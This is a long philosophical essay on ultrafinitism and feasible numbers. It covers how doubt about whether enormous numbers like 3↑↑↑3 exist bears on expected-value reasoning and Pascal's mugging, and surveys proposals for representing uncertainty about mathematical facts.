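Rohit Parikh found a way to study feasible numbers with ordinary logic. According to *A very short history of ultrafinitism* (Cherubin and Mannucci, 2011), his 1971 paper adds the word "feasible" to standard arithmetic. Zero is feasible, and so is the successor of any feasible number, but an exponential tower of a thousand 2s is not. Induction doesn't apply to statements containing the new word, because otherwise one could prove in a few lines that every number is feasible.

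Strictly speaking, these axioms contradict each other, because someone could apply the successor rule over and over until it reached the tower. Parikh proved that no short enough proof arrives at a contradiction. (If the last axiom says only that *some* number is not feasible, without naming one, then according to Carbone and Semmes (1996), in *Looking from the inside and from the outside*, the theory is consistent outright.)

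A proof about a number can take far fewer steps than counting to it. Forty short steps are enough to pass Yessenin-Volpin's limit of 10^12. If n + 1 is feasible whenever n is, then applying the rule twice shows that n + 2 is also feasible. As a commenter on *Exponentiation goes wrong first* points out, applying each new rule twice gives n + 4, then n + 8, and so on. After forty doublings, 0 + 2^40 is feasible, and 2^40 is more than 10^12. To keep his limit, Yessenin-Volpin has to reject part of ordinary logic as well as induction.

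If products of feasible numbers are feasible, Isles's number is even easier to reach, because squaring 2 sixteen times gives 2^65536. Squaring doesn't help with 3↑↑↑3, because the number of squarings needed is itself an exponential tower only about two levels shorter.

There is a better method, due to Robert Solovay, which *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* sets out. It stacks up classes much as Nelson did. Let F₀ be the feasible numbers. A number x is in F₁ if raising any member of F₀ to the power x gives another member of F₀. It is in F₂ if raising any member of F₁ to the power x gives another member of F₁, and so on. Each class is closed under multiplication, because (z^x)^y = z^(xy), and each contains 2. For 2↑↑5, the proof then goes:

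- 2 is in F₄, so squaring a member of F₃ gives a member of F₃. Since 2 is in F₃, so is 2^2 = 4.
- 4 is in F₃ and 2 is in F₂, so 2^4 = 16 is in F₂.
- 16 is in F₂ and 2 is in F₁, so 2^16 = 65,536 is in F₁.
- 65,536 is in F₁ and 2 is in F₀, so 2^65536 is in F₀, which means it is feasible.

Nelson's difficulty remains, because no single class is closed under exponentiation and each extra level of the tower requires a new class. But the number of lines in the proof grows only in proportion to the tower's height, and the method works equally well for towers of 3s. Each class's definition, written out in full, is about twice as long as the one before, so the proof has to rely on abbreviations for tall towers.

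Refutations can't be much shorter than this. Without intermediate lemmas like the ones above, a proof that a number n is feasible must use the successor rule at least n times. If it used the rule fewer times, it would miss the step from some smaller number to the next, and one could suppose without contradiction that feasibility ended there. Lemmas make a proof shorter, and a standard procedure called cut elimination removes them. The resulting proof can be enormously longer, but no longer than a tower whose height is roughly proportional to the size of the original proof. Refuting the claim that a tower is infeasible therefore takes a proof whose size is at least roughly proportional to the tower's height.

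The examples differ in how long a proof of feasibility they need. Anyone who accepts these rules but denies that 2↑↑5 is feasible can be refuted in a page. For 3↑↑↑3, Solovay's method needs 7,625,597,484,986 classes above F₀. A computer might print such a proof if it used abbreviations, but no person could read it. For the mugger's 3↑↑↑↑3, the number of classes would itself be far larger than 3↑↑↑3, so someone who accepts the rules but denies that 3↑↑↑↑3 is feasible will never meet a contradiction by this method.

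That protects the ultrafinitist from refutation but is weak evidence for the view. The theory is still inconsistent by ordinary standards, and the contradiction is out of reach only because its derivation is too long. *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm* (2018) suggests a more favourable interpretation, on which a theory can be consistent within one stretch of the numbers and become inconsistent only in a longer one.

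*Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) explains that Parikh also proposed a more moderate repair, which was to keep induction only for statements that only concern numbers up to a stated bound. The resulting system of *bounded induction* can't prove that 2^n exists for every n. But Hamkins notes that it does prove that 2^100 exists, and so does Robinson arithmetic, a system too weak to prove that a + b always equals b + a. Bounded induction therefore leaves open whether powers always exist, which is much less radical than denying that some particular power does.

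### The objection from vagueness

The best-known attack on ultrafinitism is Michael Dummett's 1975 paper "Wang's Paradox", which calls the view strict finitism. The paradox is a version of the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap. 0 is a small number, and if n is small then so is n + 1, so every number seems small. The same argument can be made with "feasible" in place of "small".

Dummett calls a collection *weakly infinite* if its members can be ordered with no last member, and *weakly finite* if, for some finite number n, they can be ordered with no nth member. His example, from Yessenin-Volpin, is the heartbeats in someone's childhood. A person who is a child at one heartbeat is still a child at the next, so childhood has no last heartbeat. Yet nobody's childhood contains a trillion heartbeats. The feasible numbers would also have to be both weakly infinite and weakly finite,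 and Dummett concludes that no collection is both.

Many vague words lead to contradiction over chains of reasoning short enough to write out, so the problem is not only that the chain from 0 to an infeasible number is too long for anyone to complete. A few hundred colour patches, for example, can lead from red to yellow without any visible difference between neighbours. Dummett argues that observational words like these are incoherent, so no consistent logic can govern them. The chain to 10^12 can also be made short, since forty doublings starting from 1 are enough to pass it, but no such shortcut reaches 3↑↑↑↑3.

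Later philosophers have mostly attacked the assumptions of Dummett's argument. Haniková reports two of these replies. Crispin Wright (1982) points out that "weakly finite" is hard to define using a finite number n, because a strict finitist may not share the ordinary notion of finiteness. Dean observes that Yessenin-Volpin explicitly rejected some of the traditional assumptions Dummett relies on. Ofra Magidor argued in 2007 that Dummett's case for inconsistency needs an unstated assumption that a strict finitist can reject.

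Haniková tried to build the collections that Dummett thought impossible. She used Alternative Set Theory, which Petr Vopěnka developed partly to deal with vagueness. Her attempt reproduced some but not all features of Yessenin-Volpin's feasible numbers. She adds that one failed attempt has little bearing on whether ultrafinitism is coherent.

The boundary of the feasible numbers, if there is one, is vague, but this matters less for a mugger's threat than for the foundations of mathematics, because 3↑↑↑↑3 would be far beyond it. Similarly, people cannot say exactly when childhood ends, but they know that a man of ninety isn't a child.

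### Arithmetic with a largest number

Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, avoids the puzzle about successors more simply by holding that there is a largest number. Hamkins studies a precise theory of this kind, which he calls *finite arithmetic*. It has a last number N, and any sum or product that would exceed N is undefined. Induction applies in full to the numbers that exist.

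Many people find it arbitrary for the numbers to stop at N rather than N + 1. Hamkins gives this objection a mathematical form by showing that anyone who has the numbers up to N can describe a longer series using only those numbers.

Suppose the largest number, N, is 1,000,000. The largest number whose square exists is then 1,000. There are 10^15 strings of five "digits" if each digit is a number from 0 to 999. Comparing these strings, or adding or multiplying them by the methods taught in primary school, requires only numbers below 1,000 and their sums and products, all of which exist. The strings therefore behave like the numbers from 0 to 10^15 − 1, which go well beyond the square of N. They also satisfy all the axioms of finite arithmetic, with a new largest number.

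The larger system can be described within the smaller one in this way, and it contains the smaller one as its first part. Within each system, one can also define how that system matches its copy in the other. Logicians call two such systems *bi-interpretable*. Hamkins concludes that stopping at N was unnecessary, and that finite arithmetic can't be the final account of what numbers there are.

Repeating the construction gives longer and longer series. If the original N is an ordinary number, the series together make up all the ordinary natural numbers. But an ultrafinitist can ask how many repetitions it takes to reach 3↑↑↑3. Each repetition raises the largest number to roughly the power 2.5, so starting from a million, the number of repetitions needed would be an exponential tower almost as tall as the one for 3↑↑↑3. The construction makes any *particular* stopping point look arbitrary,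 but it doesn't prove to a sceptic that 3↑↑↑3 can be reached.

Hamkins himself suggests treating ultrafinitism as a form of *potentialism*, the view that mathematical objects are never all there at once, although there could always be more. On this view, different ideas of what is feasible give different possible number systems. In a system that ends at N, N has no successor, but every number *could* have one in a larger system. This also makes sense of Yessenin-Volpin's slow answers, since he was prepared to accept each new number if Friedman would wait.

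### "Does not exist" and "has no determinate answer"

In April 2025 the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane organised a conference on ultrafinitism at Columbia University, where Hamkins, Haniková, Parikh, Zeilberger, Wright and Dean spoke. The announcement, Columbia University's *Ultrafinitism* (2025), distinguishes the version of the view on which very large numbers do not exist from the version on which certain questions about them have no determinate answers. Hamkins's paper grew out of his talk at the conference, and the organisers planned a two-volume special issue of *Philosophia Mathematica*.

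The two versions differ on the announcement's own example, which is whether there is a fact of the matter about 10^(10^(10+1)+1) + 1 being prime. The number isn't prime. Since 10 is one less than 11, any odd power of 10 is one less than a multiple of 11. The exponent here is 10^11 + 1, which is odd, so adding 1 to the power gives a multiple of 11.

Someone who thinks the number doesn't exist has to treat this as a result about the expression, namely that the rules for handling it lead to "multiple of 11". Someone who accepts the number but thinks some questions about it are indeterminate can accept the result as true of the number. The same goes for the last digit of 3↑↑↑3, which is 7 by a similar argument. They can still doubt that the *first* digit of 3↑↑↑3 is determinate. On the ordinary view, one of the nine candidates is correct and nobody knows which, while on the indeterminacy view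 there may be no correct answer.

The facts about a number can also be settled even if, in a sense, the number doesn't exist. Hamkins shows that if a sum or product is undefined in a system with a largest number, its basic properties, such as whether it is prime, are the same in every taller system that includes it. The result doesn't extend to exponentials in general.

Zeilberger takes the more radical position. According to Quanta Magazine, he regards infinity as "completely nonsense" and would replace the continuous number line with a "discrete necklace" of values separated by tiny gaps, so that calculus would use finite differences. Clarke-Doane argues that if the world might contain only finitely many things, the mathematics that describes it shouldn't assume infinitely many from the start. He also thinks that people have dismissed ultrafinitism because developing it looks hopeless,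 not because they have good arguments against it.

The physicist Sean Carroll, who also spoke at the conference, puts the burden of proof on those who doubt infinity. Even evidence that the universe is finite wouldn't settle the question, because mathematicians could reply that their subject need not describe the physical world. But Carroll thinks ultrafinitism would be hard to maintain if the physical world turned out to contain infinities.

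Most of these positions assume that numbers become more doubtful as they get larger. *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm* raises the possibility that numbers could instead become available earlier if they are easier to describe. An ultrafinitist might then accept 2^(2^100) before many smaller numbers whose digits follow no pattern. By that measure, 3↑↑↑3 would become available very early, since it takes only five symbols to write. A mugger could threaten exactly 3↑↑↑3 people, even though he would have no way to specify nearly all the smaller numbers.

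## Using a stake that may not be a determinate number

Suppose someone takes the doubts about 3↑↑↑3 seriously but isn't sure they are right. She can either save one life for certain or take a gamble that has a probability p, equal to one in 10^20, of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If 3↑↑↑3 names a number in the ordinary way, the gamble has by far the higher expected value. How much her doubt changes this depends on where she puts it in the calculation.

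### Multiplying by a credence that the number exists

She could treat this doubt like any other and assign a credence d to the claim that 3↑↑↑3 names a number. Suppose the payoff is worth nothing if the claim is false. The gamble is then worth d × p × 3↑↑↑3 lives.

A low d makes no practical difference. If d is one in a million, it subtracts 6 from the base-10 logarithm of the gamble's value, on top of the 20 that p subtracts. The product still lies between the same two towers of tens as 3↑↑↑3. Even a d with a trillion zeros after the decimal point would leave the gamble far ahead.

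The gamble is worth less than one life only if d is smaller than 10^20 divided by 3↑↑↑3. An ultrafinitist can specify a credence that small only by using 3↑↑↑3 or some equally doubtful expression, so no positive credence available to her is small enough. She must either set d to exactly 0 or accept the gamble. But setting d to 0 means being certain that ordinary arithmetic is wrong here, and no later argument could change her mind.

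### Leaving the expected value undefined

She might object that 0 is the wrong payoff to enter when the expression names nothing. A payoff of 0 would mean that the gamble saves nobody, whereas she suspects that there is no number to enter. One term of the sum would then have no value, so the total would have none either, and the gamble would be neither better than, worse than, nor as good as saving one life for certain.

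This seems to stop the gamble from dominating, but it makes the expected value of the alternative undefined too, because there is some tiny chance that the person she saves will go on to save 3↑↑↑3 others. Even staying in bed has an undefined expected value. If she gives every option some chance of the doubtful payoff, she can't use expected value to choose between any of them, even when deciding only whether to save one life or none.

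Uncertainty about morality raises a similar problem. Nihilism is the view that nothing is better or worse than anything else. Jacob Ross argued that a rational person may assume for practical purposes that nihilism is false, since it gives no reason to favour any option and so leaves her other reasons unopposed. MacAskill (2013), in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, replies that Ross's principle conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to circular preferences. He also argues that nihilism, and incomparability more generally, is "infectious", which he considers a serious problem for including moral uncertainty in expected-value reasoning.

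Ross's move would not help with 3↑↑↑3 anyway, because ignoring the possibility that the expression names nothing amounts to setting d to 1, which restores the gamble's full value.

A more limited repair is to cancel whatever two options have in common. If saving a life and staying in bed lead to the payoff that may not be a determinate number in exactly the same circumstances, an agent can leave that payoff out of both and compare the rest. But if the chances of the payoff differ by even one in 10^50, an undefined term remains.

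### Allowing the expression several values

Alternatively, 3↑↑↑3 may have many admissible values, with nothing to settle which is correct. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops rules for choosing in cases like this. He calls each acceptable way of settling an indeterminate matter a *sharpening*. A claim is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others.

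His main example comes from Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha enters a machine, a man called Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alpha cares only about himself and can either invest money now, which will make Omega rich, or spend it on a party. The table adds a third option, where Alpha gets a small bonus for flipping a coin to decide between the other two.

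| Alpha's choice | Value if Alpha is Omega | Value if he is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject the investment | +10 | −90 |
| Flip a coin, with a bonus of 1 | +56 | −94 |

If Alpha had an ordinary 50% chance of surviving, investing would have an expected value of 0 and rejecting −40, so he should invest. But Williams thinks indeterminacy gives Alpha no probabilities to average with. Under a rule called *Caprice*, an option is permissible if it is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may invest or reject. He may not flip the coin, which is best on neither sharpening, and Williams concludes that action under indeterminacy "does not tolerate compromise". Williams adds a rule called *Randomize*, under which Alpha picks arbitrarily, and his chance of picking an option equals the share of sharpenings on which it is best.

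These rules were designed for cases like survival and borderline colours, and Williams warns that a rule suited to one kind of indeterminacy may not suit another. If they apply to 3↑↑↑3, the result depends on which values are admissible. Some ultrafinitists accept that the number exists but doubt that it has a determinate first digit. On every sharpening of that view, the number lies between the same two towers of tens, so the gamble is determinately better. The gamble is also determinately better if the sharpenings are number systems that end at different points and the payoff counts as the largest number in each, because it is better in every system that goes beyond 10^20.

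The sure life becomes permissible only if the payoff is worth at most 10^20 lives on some sharpening, for instance because it is worth nothing there. In that case, the size of 3↑↑↑3 no longer matters. Randomize depends on what share of sharpenings favour the gamble, not how strongly they favour it. If one sharpening in a million favours it, she takes the gamble with a probability of one in a million, whereas with a credence of one in a million that the number exists, she would take it every time. However, there is no obvious way to measure the share of sharpenings for an arithmetical expression.

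The rules also need an addition for repeated choices. Suppose she pays five dollars for the gamble, and the seller then offers to buy it back for half the price. Buying is best on one sharpening and selling is best on another, but doing both loses $2.50 and leaves her without the gamble. To prevent this, Williams discards, after each action, the sharpenings on which that action was not best. If she happened to buy the gamble, she would have to treat 3↑↑↑3 as an enormous number from then on and accept the next gamble like it. Williams offers two interpretations of the discarding. It may only keep her actions consistent, or she may really have made up her mind, though arbitrarily.

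Adam Elga raised a further puzzle. Suppose Alpha can earn a small bonus by waiting five minutes before he decides. Waiting seems obviously sensible because he keeps all his options, but if he expects to choose at random later, waiting has the same values as the coin flip and is forbidden. One of Williams's replies is to assume that, on each sharpening, Alpha will later make the choice that is best on that sharpening. Waiting is then worth +101 if he is Omega and −89 if he isn't, which makes it the best option in both cases.

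Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, shows that rules like these can permit pointless choices. His example involves payments to someone who goes through the machine, but the same problem arises with 3↑↑↑3. Suppose the reasoner can save a life, save a life and also get a chance p of the doubtful payoff, or give up the life for a chance of 2p. If the payoff is enormous, the chance of 2p is best. If the payoff is worth nothing, saving the life is best, and equally good with or without the added chance. Saving the life without the added chance is therefore tied for best on one sharpening, and so permissible, even though accepting the chance is never worse and may be far better. Bales concludes that a rule has to exclude an option if some other option is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one.

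Bales leaves open whether compromises should be allowed. If they are, he considers it too permissive to accept every option that survives this test, because a compromise could then be acceptable even if it gained two cents on one sharpening and lost about fifty dollars on another. He suggests adding up each option's value across the sharpenings and choosing the option with the highest total. This works well for small sums, but a single sharpening on which 3↑↑↑3 has its ordinary value would make the gamble's total enormous. The reasoner can avoid this only by refusing to weigh amounts on one sharpening against amounts on another, and that refusal also rules out sensible compromises.

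*Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) sorts the options for giving moral guidance in indeterminate cases into three categories, so there are still several competing theories.

### Comparing outcomes without counting them

The reasoner could instead leave the number out and ask which outcomes she prefers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, recommended something like this in a 2022 online discussion. He thought it unhelpful to argue about the size of utilities, because people's intuitions are about preferences.

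To evaluate the gamble, she would imagine the outcome described and ask what chance of it she would accept in place of one life for certain. If she refuses a chance of one in 10^20, she values that outcome at less than 10^20 lives. If she would accept one in a billion, she values it at a billion lives or more. She never has to multiply anything by 3↑↑↑3, and she may refuse the gamble even if she is sure the number exists.

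The disadvantage is that she wanted the calculation to tell her whether to take the gamble, and now she has to supply the answer herself. The method can still guide her if her answers to easier questions constrain her answers to harder ones. The method also assumes that she understands the description well enough to have a preference about it. An ultrafinitist may doubt this, although even an ultrafinitist can follow a rule that ranks 3↑↑↑4 people above 3↑↑↑3.

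### Soares and Christiano on enormous populations

The 2022 discussion followed a proof by Christiano that unbounded utilities conflict with some basic principles of rational preference. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, objected that the proof relies on combining infinitely many gambles into one. The St Petersburg game is a standard example of such a combination. Each successive prize is twice as large and half as likely, so the expected value is infinite.

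Soares listed several guesses about how the problem might be resolved, including that "some sort of ultrafinitism wins the day". An ultrafinitist might have no use for infinite combinations of probabilities and little reason to worry about very large numbers. Other people might describe the ultrafinitist's utilities as unbounded, but a properly functioning ultrafinitist would not. Soares said he had not thought about the subject very much.

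Christiano agreed that one could reject his proof's assumption of preferences over every possible probability distribution, but he thought our situation already resembled the St Petersburg game. Universes with 3↑↑↑3 people seemed to him only about 2^1000 times less likely than our own, and dividing 3↑↑↑3 by 2^1000 removes only about 300 digits. To avoid the problem, a reasoner would need to give such universes a probability of at most about 1 in 3↑↑↑3. Christiano said he had never heard anyone seriously argue for being perfectly confident that the world isn't giant.

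Christiano also argued that ruling out the troublesome cases as impossible would not justify the preferences that led to them. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and then discovers that B can never happen. Her remaining preferences are consistent, but she still has reason to distrust the intuitions behind them, unless those intuitions had somehow been responding to B's impossibility all along, which he thought unlikely here.

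Both arguments were replies to Soares's general proposal to restrict which gambles count, and they are weaker against ultrafinitism. An ultrafinitist can say that "a universe with 3↑↑↑3 people" describes nothing, so there is no possibility to assign a probability to and no B to have preferences about. Christiano's estimate assumes that the phrase describes something. His point about preferences is harder for an ultrafinitist to answer, because the same intuitions apply to populations that an ultrafinitist accepts.

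Soares said the comparison with our actual situation shifted his view a little. He was still comfortable using probabilities for whether a shop has milk, but suspected that the mistake was treating entire universes as outcomes in the same way. Christiano himself answered that value doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the universe. He might care twice as much about a universe of 10^30 people as about one of 10^20, or only slightly more, but not 10^10 times as much.

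### Stakes that fit on one line

If there were a largest number, no game could have infinitely many prizes, so the sum for the St Petersburg game would end. But tiny probabilities could still dominate a decision. Soares used 10^50, which has only 51 digits, as a rough number of happy people whose lives might depend on what people do now. A one in 10^40 chance of saving that many people has a higher expected value than saving a billion for certain.

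An ultrafinitist could reject 10^50 by insisting on Yessenin-Volpin's counting standard. But that standard also excludes 10^12, although governments routinely work with budgets of trillions. It also leaves a milder form of the same problem. A person counting one number per second could reach a hundred million in a little over three years, and a one-in-ten-million chance of saving that many lives would still be worth more than saving nine people for certain.

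The preferences that Christiano distrusted also cause problems at this scale. He mentioned an intuition that it is worth taking a 1% risk to double the size of the world. Suppose a reasoner starts with ten billion people and repeatedly accepts a 1% chance of losing everyone to double the population. After 133 of these trades, she has about a 26% chance of a population of 10^50. After 4,600, the chance that anyone is left is less than one in 10^20, and the population she hopes for is a number of about 1,400 digits, which would fit on a page.

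## Representing doubt about mathematical facts

To choose between stopping a threat to BB(6) people and stopping one to 3↑↑↑↑3 people, a reasoner needs a credence about which number is larger. Standard probability theory does not allow her to be uncertain about this, because it assumes logical omniscience.

### Why every theorem gets probability 1

In the standard theory, the probability of a statement is the total probability of the possible worlds in which it is true. If A implies B, then B is true in every world where A is true, so B must be at least as probable as A. Someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be just as certain of every theorem, however long its proof, and must give probability 0 to any statement the axioms refute.

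In *Probability and Statistics*, Gaifman describes a system he published with Snir in 1982, in which possible worlds differ only in their empirical facts. The mathematics is the same in all of them, so every mathematical truth has probability 1, even if nobody can prove it.

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms are a standard foundation for expected-value reasoning, raised the problem in 1967. A person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it first to comply fully with Savage's theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether anyone could improve the theory on this point. He guessed that the attempt would "entail paradox" (quoted in Lipman 1999, *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*), but said he couldn't demonstrate this.

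Lipman's example is a choice between $100 and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and otherwise contains $200. If the digit is not 1, the box contains $200 in every possible world, so under the standard theory it is equivalent to $200 in cash. Someone who gives the digit a one in ten chance of being 1 would value the box at 0.9 × $200 = $180. She would therefore rather have $190 in cash, a preference that is a mistake under the standard theory.

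### Betting against someone who knows the digit

A common argument for obeying the probability axioms assumes that credences are prices. If a person's credence in a statement is 0.6, she will buy or sell a ticket for 60 cents if it pays a dollar when the statement is true. A *Dutch book* is a set of such trades that loses her money however things turn out. For example, she might have a credence of 0.6 that the googolth digit of π is odd and 0.6 that it is even. A bookmaker can sell her both tickets for $1.20, and exactly one will pay a dollar.

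Now suppose she gives each of the ten possible digits a credence of 1/10, which seems sensible. If the digit is 7, a bookmaker can buy the ticket on 7 from her for ten cents and collect a dollar. The digit is 7 in every possible world, so by the definition this is also a Dutch book. She can avoid one only by giving the true digit a credence of 1 and each of the other nine a credence of 0.

But this bookmaker has to know the digit, whereas the one who sold both parity tickets needed to know only her prices. Losing to someone who knows the digit is like losing to someone who has already seen how a coin landed, and it shows that she lacked information, which she already knew. MacFie's *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) develops a model of fair bets on unproved statements and a financial version in which the traders looking for a risk-free profit have limited computational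 resources.

### Coherence over what has been worked out

Ian Hacking answered Savage in the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows, so the axioms apply only to what she has worked out. Hacking pointed out that someone can know A and know that A implies B, yet not know B because she has never put the two together. On his account, she may have a credence of 1/10 in each of the ten digits, but she may not have a credence of 0.6 in both odd and even if she has noticed that a digit can't be both.

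Hacking's idea makes it hard to criticise someone who never thinks anything through. Richard Pettigrew (2021), in *Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning*, builds on the idea and adds an account of when ignorance of a logical fact is irrational. He still thinks that an ideal agent, with no limits on computation or memory, should be logically omniscient.

The statistician I. J. Good used the term *dynamic probability* for a credence that can change through thinking alone. In chess, the position and the rules settle whether White can force a win, yet a player's confidence changes as she analyses. The Chessprogramming wiki page on Good applies the same idea to theorems by treating the search for a proof as a game tree. Working back from the ends of a complete tree shows whether the theorem is true. If the analysis stops early, one can assign a "superficial probability" to each end and work back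 from those.

A dynamic probability is a person's credence at a particular stage of thinking, so two people with the same evidence can reasonably have different credences if one has thought for longer. Good's idea doesn't guarantee that a person's credences at any one stage are consistent with each other. Later work has looked for such guarantees. For example, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that refines its probabilities over time.

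### Treating implications as things to learn

Daniel Garber (1983) kept the probability axioms but applied them to more statements. He treated "A implies B" as an elementary statement, with no internal structure that the axioms could use. A person can then be unsure of it just as she can be unsure whether it will rain. One rule connects it to the other statements: if A is true and A implies B, then B is true.

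Garber wanted to solve the *problem of old evidence*. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right figure, and physicists counted this strongly in the theory's favour. But on the standard account, a fact that already has a credence of 1 can't support a theory. Garber's answer is that the support came from learning that general relativity implies the shift.

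Suppose a physicist starts with these credences:

| | The theory implies the shift | It doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The theory is true | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| The theory is false | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Her credence in the theory is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. When she learns of the implication, she discards the right-hand column, and her credence rises to 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. With other starting numbers, it could have fallen. Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* added conditions under which it rises.

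For the digit of π, Garber's rule requires only that her credence in "the digit is 7" be at least as high as her credence in "the axioms imply that the digit is 7", so both credences can be 1/10.

Garber's reasoner still has to be certain of every *tautology*, meaning a statement that is true purely because of how "and", "or" and "not" combine its parts. A statement with a hundred elementary parts has about 10^30 combinations of truth and falsehood to check, so Garber has reduced logical omniscience but not removed it.

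### Limiting deduction

In 2004, Gaifman proposed a framework that replaces logical consequence with a restricted version, meant to match what a reasoner with limited capacities can deduce. One of his examples is the claim that 2^400 − 593 is prime. A randomised test gives this claim a probability of at least 1 − 2^−40, so the chance of error is below one in a trillion. Gaifman describes proofs and refutations of such claims as impractically long. Software can now settle the question in seconds for a number of this size (121 digits), but his point still holds for large enough numbers.

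Capping the length of proofs does not by itself allow a reasoner to doubt theorems that have long proofs. Every long proof is a chain of short ones, so if each short step from A to B requires B to be at least as probable as A, the theorem must be at least as probable as the axioms. To doubt such a theorem, the reasoner must have no credences about some of the intermediate statements or be free to ignore some of the steps.

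The forum post *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* describes a robot that has ten seconds to guess the last digit of the trillionth prime. The robot respects only the implications it can derive in that time. It assigns everything else the most evenly spread probabilities that fit what it has proved.

The post works through a case with three statements, A, B and C, exactly one of which is true. At first the robot treats all eight combinations of truth and falsehood as equally likely, so A has probability 1/2. Proving that at least one statement is true raises this to 4/7. Proving that A and B can't both be true lowers it to 2/5, and proving the same for A and C lowers it to 1/4. These two correct proofs make the robot less confident in A even if A is the true statement. Proving that B and C can't both be true then raises A's probability to 1/3, although that theorem doesn't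 mention A.

In *Bayesianism for Non-Ideal Agents*, Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring (2022) object that some proposals replace logical omniscience with another logical idealisation, while others give up every standard of logical competence. Their own version of Bayesianism explicitly describes what an agent can infer with limited cognitive resources and requires the agent's credences to respect those inferences.

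### Impossible worlds

Another option is to add impossible worlds, such as one where the 10,000th digit of √2 is different. *Impossible states at work* explains that these worlds matter for choice as well as belief because expected-value models build on models of belief and inherit their idealisations.

Lipman sees three difficulties with adding every such world at the start. First, if someone can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2, the theory needs at least 100,000 worlds instead of one, and it assumes sensible preferences over a vastly larger set of bets. Second, some of the worlds are very strange. Modeling a person who fails to notice that 200 × 1 = 200 requires a world where that equation is false. Third, Savage's axioms require sensible preferences even after a person learns something inconsistent. In Lipman's example, the person learns that envelope a holds $10 more than b,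 b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more than a.

Lipman's solution is to start from the person's choices. If two pieces of information are logically equivalent but she chooses differently depending on which one she hears, he adds an impossible world where one is true and the other isn't. The impossible worlds, their probabilities and their payoffs are part of a description of her behaviour, as her utilities are. He proves that such a description exists under fairly weak conditions.

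One of these conditions excludes an ordinary kind of limited reasoner. Suppose she has time to deduce J from I, or K from J, but not K from I. Then she learns at least as much from I as from J, and at least as much from J as from K, but not as much from I as from K. Lipman's construction requires this relation to be transitive, so he has to rule her out. His theory also describes choices without recommending any, so it can fit both a person who refuses $199 for the box and one who accepts $5.

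In *Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience* (2022), Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo represent one person's state of mind by several sets of credences, each of which guides choice in different conditions. Someone asked whether 17 × 23 is 391 may say yes at once, yet be unable to answer when asked for a factor of 391. Elga and Rayo require each set to respect obvious logical facts, and they apply expected value to the choice of what to think about next. The drawback is that a person may bet on the same fact at different odds, depending on how the question comes up.

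### Measuring incoherence

All these proposals allow some credences that the standard theory rules out. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, restate an alternative they published in 2012. They keep the standard theory, accept that doubt about a digit of π is incoherent, and measure how incoherent it is by the size of the sure loss relative to the size of the bets.

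A simple way to scale the loss is to divide it by the total face value of the tickets. The reasoner with ten credences of 1/10 loses 90 cents on a one-dollar ticket, a rate of 0.9. If she works out that the digit is odd and gives 1/5 to each odd digit, the rate falls to 0.8. The measure therefore records some progress before she has the answer. Seidenfeld and colleagues think a reply to Savage should explain how someone can learn just by computing.

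However, a low rate on this scale is not enough to show that she has reasoned well. If she gives every digit a credence of 1/2, her credences add up to 5, and anyone could sell her all ten tickets for five dollars and pay her back one dollar. Yet she can lose at most 50 cents per dollar of face value on any combination of bets, so her rate is 0.5, which is lower than the rate for the sensible credences of 1/10.

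### The explosion argument

Under a rule of logic called the *principle of explosion*, a contradiction implies every statement. In *Logical Uncertainty*, a wiki entry on the AI safety research forum Alignment Forum, Bloom and Demski use this rule to raise a problem for credences like 0.5 in "the googolth digit of π is odd". Let Q be the false statement about the digit's parity. Q has a credence of 0.5, and because it is false, it implies everything, including that the bettor will win $1 billion. The credence in winning must then be at least 0.5, so a bet on the digit is worth at least $500 million, which Bloom and Demski call absurd.

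If the prize were 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, even a tiny credence in a single false equation would dominate the decision, as in Pascal's mugging.

The argument fails at the step from "Q implies that I win" to "my credence in winning is at least 0.5". That step relies on the rule that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the rule covers every implication, the true claim about the digit's parity gets a credence of 1 and Q gets 0, so the reasoner can't have a credence of 0.5 in Q. If it covers only implications she has worked out, she can keep the 0.5, but she hasn't derived that she wins a billion dollars from either "the digit is odd" or "the digit is even". To derive that by explosion, she would first have to refute one of them.

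The mistake is easy to miss because the letter Q can stand for two sentences that she gives different credences. She gives 0 to "The wrong parity is right", which is an obvious contradiction, and 0.5 to "The digit is odd". If the digit is even, Q stands for both. The same reasoning would also show that she has at least a 50% chance of *losing* a billion dollars, since a contradiction implies that too.

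Garber's framework lets us check this with numbers. The reasoner is sure that one parity is false and so implies everything, but she doesn't know which. She gives 0.5 to the case where the digit is odd and "even" implies everything, and 0.5 to the case where the digit is even and "odd" implies everything. Garber's rule requires a case to include her winning the billion dollars only if a parity is true in that case and also implies that she wins. She gives such cases zero credence, so her credence in winning can stay as low as it was.

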